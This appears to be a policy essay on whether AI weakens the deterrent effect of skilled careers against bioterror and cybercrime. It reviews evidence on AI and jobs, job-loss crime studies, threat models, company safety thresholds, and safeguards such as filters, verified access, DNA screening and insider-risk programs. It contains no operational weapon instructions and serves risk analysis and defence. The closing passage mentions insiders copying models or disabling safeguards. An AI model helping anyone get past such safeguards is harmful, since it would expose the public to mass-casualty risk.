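AI could also weaken the safeguard without giving anyone new abilities. If it makes skilled work less valuable, people who can already do serious harm will have less to lose by doing it. So far, employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for some skilled work, but skilled careers in general have not collapsed. Losing a job leads people to commit more crime, but the evidence is about ordinary crimes, not the rare, grave ones that worry Amodei.

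### How AI could change what a career is worth

Under Ehrlich's rule, crime becomes more tempting as lawful work pays less. AI makes lawful work less rewarding if employers need fewer skilled people or pay them less, and more rewarding if skilled people get more done with AI and employers compete to hire them.

Which of these happens depends partly on how much demand for their work grows as it gets cheaper. Suppose AI lets each programmer write twice as much software. If customers then want 1.5 times as much software, companies need 25 percent fewer programmers. If customers want three times as much, companies need 50 percent more programmers.

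Even a pay rise might not make programmers less likely to break the law, because AI, like schooling, can also raise what they could earn from crime. A programmer whose salary doubles may be more tempted than before if she could now steal five times as much.

How much a skilled worker stands to lose from a conviction depends on how long she expects her career to last, as well as on her current pay. Imagine a programmer who earns $60,000 a year more than she could with a criminal record, and who could make $12,000 a year from crime in the evenings. If she expects to work for another 30 years, a conviction would cost her $1.8 million in pay, and a yearly chance of getting caught of about one in 150 would be enough to deter her. If she expects AI to take her job in five years, she has only $300,000 to lose, and the chance would have to be about one in 25. (These figures ignore prison and don't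 discount future pay.) The deterrent could therefore weaken greatly while she still had a good job, and employment figures wouldn't show it.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed American evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do or assist with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others.

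The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Base pay barely changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay in these occupations. Older workers had no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not be the cause. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. When the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. A government survey also showed a smaller gap than the payroll records between 2022 and 2024, about 2 points compared with 13, and the survey's margin of error included zero. However, the gap kept widening long after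 the pandemic boom had reversed, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

France shows a similar pattern among young workers. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. The drop amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But terminations were also falling, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ clearly from that at other firms. In an earlier note, the Banque de France (2026) reported that the manufacturing and service firms using AI most intensively tended to expect faster job growth.

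Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada found that employment had generally grown since ChatGPT's release, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for younger and less educated workers, but some of these trends began before AI was widely available. A later agency study found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites the agency's finding that almost 90 percent of Canadian firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment.

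Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is also a large part of what would make an experienced specialist dangerous, so the people best able to cause harm today still seem to have careers to lose, which is fairly reassuring. If AI is hurting anyone's prospects, it is mainly hurting those of recent graduates, who have more book learning than practice. They are less capable of causing harm on their own, but AI might supply some of what they lack.

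### Programmers and life scientists

Programming shows the clearest signs of change. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reported that employment in computer programming had begun to fall over the previous two years in France and the United States, even though the value of the industry's output was rising. Young people entering the field seemed to be the most affected. According to redim.ca, coding jobs in Canada grew overall, but mainly among people aged 30 to 49, while employment of coders under 30 stagnated.

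Young American programmers who did find work were not obviously worse off. After ChatGPT came out, pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than pay for older ones, though the gap later narrowed. This may only mean companies had stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners. It still suggests that young people are splitting into those with a programming career worth protecting and those who can't start one.

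Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for life scientists, whose careers matter most to Amodei's argument. The closest evidence comes from TD Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, which found that young people's wages in the United States and Canada were growing faster in jobs that AI complements, including health care and professional work in applied sciences. This is some evidence that the safeguard isn't weakening, but applied sciences include far more than biology.

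The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues indirectly suggests that AI probably cannot yet replace biologists who do laboratory work, since it cannot yet guide most novices through that work. If AI learned to guide them, it could give novices the ability to cause harm and reduce what experts have to lose at about the same time. Robots and strict rules about who may work in laboratories could separate these two effects, but we shouldn't count on biologists' careers staying secure as biology gets easier.

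### What people do after losing a job

*The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022) provides the best direct evidence on job loss and crime. The researchers linked the employment records of Brazilian men in registered jobs to criminal court cases filed between 2009 and 2017. They studied mass layoffs, which don't depend on any one worker's behavior, because a man who drinks heavily, for example, may be more likely both to get fired and to get into fights. They compared each man who lost his job with one who kept his, matching them on age, pay, time in the job, location and type of firm.

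Losing a job raised the probability of committing a crime by 23 percent over the following year, and the increase lasted for at least four years. Crimes with an economic motive rose by 43 percent and violent crimes by 17 percent. Sons who lived with a laid-off father also committed 18 percent more crime.

The result was much the same for offenders whom the police caught in the act, so greater police suspicion of unemployed people is unlikely to explain it. Almost half the court cases don't name the defendant, but this would distort the comparison only if names were missing more often for one group than for the other.

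The effect did not differ significantly by education or income. It came entirely from young workers and those new to their jobs. These groups are also the most likely to have trouble finding work if AI is reducing entry-level hiring.

Unemployment benefits prevented the increase while they lasted. In Brazil, a worker who had claimed benefits after an earlier layoff could claim again only if the two layoffs were at least 16 months apart. Workers just above and just below that limit were otherwise alike, but those who qualified committed 21 percent less crime over the next six months, enough to cancel the whole effect of losing the job. The benefits replaced about 80 percent of pay for up to five months, and crime rose as soon as they ran out.

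This suggests that a shortage of money mattered more than the loss of a career. If men had stayed honest mainly to protect their long-term prospects, five months of benefits should have made little difference, because benefits do not restore those prospects. The sons' behavior also supports this, because their own jobs and pay had not changed. Britto and colleagues attribute most of the effect to lack of cash and to psychological stress, which would also explain the rise in violence. They largely rule out idleness, because men with benefits took longer to return to work but committed less crime.

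Denmark and Norway keep similar records on individuals. Patrick Bennett and Amine Ouazad studied long-serving Danish workers who lost their jobs between 1992 and 1994, and Mari Rege and colleagues studied 361,000 Norwegian workers between 1992 and 2008. Both found that job loss increased crime. But in Denmark, unemployment benefits had no effect on crime, at least when recipients did not have to train or look for work. Danish workers may have had savings or other support, in which case something other than urgent need led them to crime. Denmark is probably a better guide than Brazil to how professionals in rich countries would behave, so paying laid-off programmers might not keep them from committing crimes.

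### Would highly skilled people react in the same way?

A degree did not seem to protect the Brazilian workers after they lost their jobs. This doesn't tell us much about scientists and senior engineers, who would be a tiny part of any national sample of workers. They usually have more savings than a young factory worker and can find other work more easily. But they may also have large mortgages and more status to lose, and losing it could create a grievance, as it may have done among the engineers Gambetta and Hertog studied.

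The crime studies also don't quite match the evidence on AI, because they follow people who lost a job, whereas AI seems so far to have reduced hiring. A graduate who never gets a first job doesn't suffer the sudden shock of losing one, but she also has no severance pay and often no right to unemployment benefits.

The Brazilian results apply best to cybercrime, which is mostly for profit. If AI left many young programmers short of money, cybercrime would probably increase, especially where the police ignore it.

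For mass killing, a change of this size would make little difference. In the invented country of 100 million adults, the expected number of people with both ability and motive was about 0.1 if the two were negatively correlated. A 23 percent increase would raise that to 0.12. Even if careers were the only reason for the correlation and AI destroyed all those careers, the number would rise only to 1, compared with 10,000 if everyone had the ability.

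This comparison could understate the risk for two reasons. First, layoffs might create new grievances as well as remove a restraint, which could push the number above 1. Benmelech and colleagues' finding about unemployment and educated suicide attackers at least shows that hard economic times can change which people choose violence. Second, the layoffs could come just as AI makes more experts capable of harm. If 20 times as many biologists had the ability and each was ten times as likely to use it, the risk from biologists would be 200 times as large. Few post-Soviet weapons scientists are known to have misused their skills after losing their pay, which suggests that a tenfold increase is a pessimistic assumption.

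### Are AI layoffs driving technology workers to criminal markets?

Press reports have claimed that skilled workers laid off because of AI are turning to crime. This is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show it, and the part about AI layoffs has the least support. Most employment studies find slower hiring but no rise in dismissals. The Bank of Canada likewise found that workers in occupations exposed to AI had more trouble finding jobs but left or lost them at about the same rate as others. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, says that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and information technology, but that employers sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons.

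The claim draws on Kaspersky's study of criminal job forums. Kaspersky partly attributed the surplus of job seekers to layoffs, but many of the job seekers were young enough to be looking for a first job. A résumé posted on these forums doesn't show whether the person lost a job because of AI, high interest rates or misconduct, or whether they went on to commit a crime. The employment figures come from the United States, France and Canada, but many of the most skilled cybercriminals live in Eastern Europe.

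Researchers could test the claim by repeating the Brazilian study for programmers, using employment and court records from a country such as Denmark. They would compare crime rates between programmers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and similar programmers who didn't, and check whether the difference was larger at firms that had replaced staff with AI. To cover people who never got hired, they could compare graduates of the same courses who finished just before and just after hiring fell.

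Criminal pay would provide another test. If many laid-off programmers were entering the criminal job market, the wages gangs offer developers should fall relative to lawful wages in the same countries. If pay rose along with the number of applicants, gangs' demand for programmers would better explain the increase. Kaspersky or a similar company could publish pay and applicant numbers by month and skill, along with what applicants say about their previous jobs.

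Court records would miss most cybercrime, because the police rarely catch the offenders. A study using them would also need a very large sample. Suppose one programmer in 1,000 is prosecuted in a normal year, and losing a job raises that rate by 43 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need records on roughly 100,000 programmers who had lost their jobs and as many who hadn't. For a crime that one person in a million commits each year, they would need about 100 million people in each group, so no study of this kind could measure how layoffs affect the risk of a virologist releasing a plague.

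## How should threat models combine motive and ability?

A threat model has to estimate how many people would try to cause a harm and how likely they are to succeed. If skilled people are more or less likely to try than others, multiplying the average chance of trying by the average chance of success gives the wrong answer, so the model needs separate estimates for each skill level.

### A sum over skill groups

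The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

N₁m₁s₁ + N₂m₂s₂ + …

with one term for each skill group. N is the number of people in the group, m is the share of them who would try in a given year, and s is the chance that someone who tries succeeds.

A hypothetical country has 10 million people, 10,000 of them experts. Each year, ten in every million non-experts attempt a terrible act, compared with one in every million experts. Experts succeed in 10 percent of their attempts, and non-experts never succeed. The expected number of successes is therefore 10,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. If AI then raises non-experts' chance of success from zero to 0.1 percent per attempt, they add 9,990,000 × 0.00001 × 0.001, or about 0.1 successes a year, so the country should expect a success roughly every ten years.

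The size of the jump depends heavily on how willing the experts were to begin with.

| Experts who would try, per million | Successes a year before AI | Successes a year after AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.001 | 0.101 | About 100-fold |
| **10 (same as others)** | 0.010 | 0.110 | 11-fold |
| **100** | 0.100 | 0.200 | Twofold |

If we assume the experts are a hundred times as willing to attack, AI multiplies the risk by 2 instead of 100, but the risk after AI is only twice as high as under the original assumption. Two people who disagree about whether AI would multiply the risk by 100 or by 11 mostly disagree about how high the risk was before AI.

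Estimates based on averages ignore the correlation between motive and ability. In the first row, the average motive is about 10 per million and the average chance of success is 0.01 percent. An estimate from these averages would be 0.01 successes a year before AI, ten times the true figure. After AI, the same method gives a figure only about 9 percent too high. A negative correlation between motive and ability therefore greatly reduces the number of successes while ability is rare, but has very little effect once ability is common.

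As with booters, past attacks are weak evidence about people who lack only the skill. In this example, the record of attacks before AI would look the same whether one or a hundred in a million non-experts wanted to attack, but the expected number of successful attacks after AI would be about 0.01 a year in the first case and 1 a year in the second.

### A model of lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, applies this kind of calculation to one scenario. In this scenario, an individual or a group of up to five people releases an engineered virus and causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000. The model excludes states and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo. Righetti multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the money and education to try, their chance of success in the laboratory,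 their chance of overcoming practical obstacles such as the police, the share who would try in a year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

He estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. In his main AI scenario, a trial has shown that AI enables another 10 percent of STEM graduates to make an influenza virus, and AI can also help them plan an attack. Hong and colleagues found no effect close to that size in their trial of mid-2025 models. The arrows show his estimates before and after AI.

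| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People worldwide** | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| **Would succeed in the laboratory** | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| **Would overcome practical obstacles** | About two-thirds | About a quarter | About a quarter |
| **Would try in a year, per million** | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti puts the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 percent at present and about 1 percent in the AI scenario. With an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90 percent range for the AI scenario runs from about 1,000 to 305,000 deaths a year, so the 14,000 figure is only a rough guide.

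His model assumes that motive rises with skill, the opposite of Amodei's claim. In it, a biology PhD is ten times as likely to try as a STEM graduate and thirty times as likely as someone with neither degree. His central figures, multiplied out, imply that PhDs account for about three-quarters of the successful attackers expected today and about a fifth of those expected in the AI scenario.

Righetti's calculation gives different results under other assumptions about motive. If AI changed only people's ability, his figures would give a fourfold increase in risk. If every group had the same motive, the increase would be about ninefold. If PhDs were only a tenth as likely to try as everyone else, it would be about tenfold. These differences are much smaller than in the invented country because Righetti thinks some people without doctorates could already succeed, whereas a hundredfold increase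 requires novices to start with almost no ability to do so.

### Wanting to and trying to

Righetti's assumption may be compatible with Amodei's, because Amodei is talking about who wants to kill on a vast scale, while Righetti is estimating who would spend at least a month of effort on it. Righetti suggests that experts in biology might do so more often because they are more aware that the option exists, and because people are more willing to start a project they expect to finish. Neither reason implies that these experts are more malicious.

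The share who would try can therefore be split in two:

m = w × q

where w is the share who want to cause the harm and q is the chance that someone who wants to actually tries. Suppose one expert in a million has the wish and half of those who have it would try, while ten in a million other people have the wish but only one in a hundred of them would try, because the rest think it hopeless. Experts are then a tenth as likely to want to attack but five times as likely to attempt it. Both Amodei and Righetti could be right.

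This distinction matters for AI because a model that makes success more likely could also raise q. Righetti allows for this by guessing that the share of non-PhDs who would try doubles, so risk in his AI scenario rises sevenfold instead of fourfold. In the numerical example, giving novices the experts' confidence would multiply their attempts by fifty. A model could also raise q without raising s by persuading people that they will succeed when they won't, which would produce more failed attempts than successful ones.

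None of Righetti's six quantities represents what a person has to lose. A career might lower q for experts, since someone who wants to cause harm may decide they would lose too much by acting. But his figures can't show whether it does, because they combine desire, confidence and restraint in one number.

### How good are the motive figures?

The figures for motive have the weakest evidence behind them, as Righetti acknowledges. He compared several kinds of event, including attempts to obtain chemical, biological and similar weapons, for which a database suggested a rate of about 0.01 per million STEM graduates a year. He also used plots to assassinate American presidents, which he considered similarly rare and specific. His main text puts such plots at about 0.1 per million people a year, but his appendix uses the same 32 plots and gets 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, since the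 32 plots took place over some 75 years among an average of about 175 million adults. His chosen rate for STEM graduates, 0.03 per million, is therefore higher than either of these comparisons supports.

Hidden attempts could justify a higher rate. Public sources record about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If would-be epidemic terrorists are equally hard to detect, their true rate could be thirty times the recorded one.

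His rates can also be checked against past cases. Applied to everyone in each group, they imply that about 80 people worldwide would have spent at least a month on such a project over the past thirty years, only one or two of them biology PhDs. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed past cases for him, found one organization since 1970 that would probably have pursued a pandemic agent if biology had made it feasible, and six more that might have. The probable case was Aum Shinrikyo, which is too large to count as a lone attacker. Either nearly all the attempts went unnoticed or the rates are too high. Both are possible, since people who give up after a few weeks of reading would leave little trace.

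Motive also varies in strength. Drawing on terrorist plots and surveys, Righetti estimates that of the people who put in a month of effort, about a third would continue for three months and only 8 percent for a year. At present, the chance that a STEM graduate succeeds comes mainly from the few who would persist for a year. AI would therefore have to help novices succeed within a few months to raise the overall chance of success by much.

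Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined median estimates put the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.1 percent now and 0.6 percent in the AI scenario, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. Some individual ranges did not overlap. The reviewers' typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. They had read Righetti's draft and his estimates first, so their agreement with him is weaker support than independent agreement would be.

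### What a larger group of experts thought

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

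The 1.5 percent figure doesn't show that the experts now put the risk that high, because they may have imagined that a model able to pass the test could also do much else. The institute's later survey, which asked different people about 2028, again found a median of 0.3 percent. Among those who answered again after learning how little AI had helped the novices in the laboratory trial, the median fell to 0.2 percent.

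The survey let motive vary with skill, but only in a separate question. According to Righetti, it asked experts and forecasters what share of people would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. Their answers implied about one in 100,000 experts and one in 10 million non-experts, a hundredfold difference. About three-quarters of the specialists surveyed had laboratory expertise, so many were judging their own profession. Righetti gave these answers little weight because some seemed absurdly high, including two that implied one person in a thousand.

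The headline forecasts are overall judgments rather than sums over skill groups, so readers can't change the assumption about motive and recalculate the total. The Forecasting Research Institute also notes that its later survey counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones. A laboratory leak requires no motive, and helping novices would do little to make leaks from professional laboratories more likely. This may partly explain why those forecasters expected a fivefold gain in novices' skill to at most roughly double the risk. The forecasters put the risk at only 1.3 percent even if half of novices could complete the trial's core tasks.

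### Cyberattacks need several models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models for different kinds of cyberattack, with attackers ranging from amateurs to states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Counting attempts separately is sensible because a thief can attack hundreds of companies, whereas someone planning an epidemic may try only once.

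The number of attackers reflects both motive and ability, since it counts people who carry out a given type of attack. The models estimate how AI would change that number, but a single figure doesn't separate the effect of people gaining the skill from the effect of people newly wanting to attack. The booter market suggests that the number can grow enormously once attacks become easy. The nine specialists who gave estimates for one of the models disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities of success.

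Murray and colleagues found that AI raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios but did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones. No single factor explained most of the increase. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers because AI risk modeling is new and their method has limitations. Still, the finding about attacker level is a reason to build some threat models around more skilled attackers than novices.

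### What company thresholds measure

AI companies mostly base their safety thresholds on ability and leave motive out. Their frameworks describe what a model could help someone do and which safeguards the company must then have in place. They have a good practical reason, since a company can test a model's ability in weeks but has no comparable test of how many people want to start an epidemic. But as Murray and colleagues point out, a company that never estimates the risk can't tell how far its safeguards have reduced it.

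Anthropic's 2024 threshold for novices covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate STEM degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised its higher threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, that threshold previously referred to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. A model now has to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet. A model could significantly help well-resourced attackers and still be unable to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could give such attackers that much help if it had no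 safeguards.

OpenAI uses a similar division. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which covers models that can meaningfully help novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create known threats. The "Critical" level includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

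A model might help ordinary biologists make a known pathogen that only specialists can make today, while giving little useful help to people with a bachelor's degree. Under these definitions, it would not clearly reach either company's threshold for novices or its threshold for new weapons. Yet ordinary biologists may be the first large group that AI makes dangerous. The definitions of a novice also largely leave out people with no technical background, including many of the loners Amodei fears, although a model that could guide them would almost certainly help a STEM graduate too.

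Google DeepMind comes closer to estimating risk. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* looked for scenarios in which the model could help attackers enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many people would attack, so the estimates include motive, at least implicitly. The company called these estimates highly uncertain. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "tracked" levels below its "critical" ones, which might catch a model that falls into the gap between novices and top specialists.

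When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable partly by looking at how often related events have happened and how severe they were. That history is useful for attacks people can already carry out, but it could be badly misleading about novices with a new ability. The company also considers whether other public models offer similar help with fewer safeguards. This makes sense for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing. OpenAI's novice threshold avoids that problem by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021.

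Recent assessments differ by subject as well as by company. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's Helen King said its models had not reached the critical level for biology, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). That August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks covers models that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and it doesn't mention the user's skill. If a model does all the work, s is nearly the same for every user, and the number of successful attacks depends on how many people try.

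### Which safeguard for which people?

If AI gives novices the ability that only people with careers used to have, no single safeguard is likely to replace the lost protection. In the invented country, AI developers would have to stop 99 percent of the novices who would otherwise succeed just to limit the total to twice its old level. Two safeguards that each stopped 90 percent would together stop 99 percent, but only if getting past one didn't make a person more likely to get past the other. An unusually capable or patient novice might well get past both.

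The main options work best against different people.

| Safeguard | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Model safeguards** | Novices, who need the most help | Models without them |
| **Verified access** | Novices and people with no professional standing | Trusted people who misuse it |
| **Supplier screening** | Anyone who needs controlled materials, especially novices | Uneven coverage; experts with plausible reasons to order |
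| **Insider-risk programs** | Experts and staff with special access | People outside institutions |

Model safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its answers and monitoring its users. These safeguards should reduce s more for novices than for experts, because novices depend on the model for steps that experts can do alone. But biologists ask many legitimate questions that resemble dangerous ones, so filters strict enough to stop novices can also obstruct useful research.

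Verified access addresses that problem by relaxing the filters for people whose identity and work the company has checked. In 2024, Anthropic proposed judging partners on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was. Axios reports that Google is widening access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity organizations. Verified access partly restores the old link between ability and having something to lose, because people in effect need a career to get the most dangerous help, and can lose both the career and the access if they abuse it.

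Righetti's figures suggest that limiting AI's full help to verified experts is worthwhile even if experts are no safer than other people. Suppose every biology PhD in his model received full help and nobody else received any. The annual chance of an epidemic would rise from about 0.16 percent to 0.28 percent, compared with 1.13 percent if everyone had the help. Restricting access would prevent nearly nine-tenths of the increase because there are so few PhDs, even though he assumes they are the group most likely to try to cause an epidemic. The calculation assumes perfect filters for everyone else, which no company has. About 85 percent of the remaining risk would come from the PhDs, so verified access makes it more important to watch trusted people.

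In supplier screening, companies that sell made-to-order DNA check their customers and orders. Unlike a filter on one company's model, screening also applies to someone using an unprotected model at home. In 2025, Righetti found no country that legally required it, and practice varied greatly between companies. A US plan relied on requiring recipients of federal research money to buy from companies that screened, but federal funds paid for only about 61 percent of American research in biology and biomedicine. Screening is likely to be weaker against a professional, who has an ordinary reason to buy biological materials, so suppliers need to check who the customer is as well as what the order contains.

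Experts in the 2025 survey thought model safeguards and screening could together remove most of the risk added by AI. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25 percent. With both safeguards, the figure fell to 0.4 percent, close to their baseline forecast of 0.3 percent. But the lower forecast assumed that developers would keep the most advanced models closed, that protections against misuse would be in place, and that major economies would make screening compulsory, so it does not show how well present rules work.

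Insider-risk programs matter most for people who already have the skill, materials or trust that other safeguards are meant to withhold. In a laboratory, a program can include checks on staff, limits on who may work alone with dangerous agents, and a safe way for colleagues to report concerns. Ivins passed official screening, so a program has to keep checking people after they pass. It also must not punish staff who ask for help, since those who fear for their careers may hide a problem until it becomes dangerous.

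Even without knowing any biology, an AI company employee who could copy a powerful model or switch off its safeguards might give novices access to everything the company was trying to withhold. In 2024 Anthropic described plans to divide up access to sensitive material, require more than one person's approval for important actions and encourage staff to report risks. In May 2025, however, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its main security standard then had to cover. In April 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to its standard for models with dangerous capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The employees these measures cover are highly paid and have excellent prospects, so the companies evidently don't consider a good career sufficient protection against misuse.
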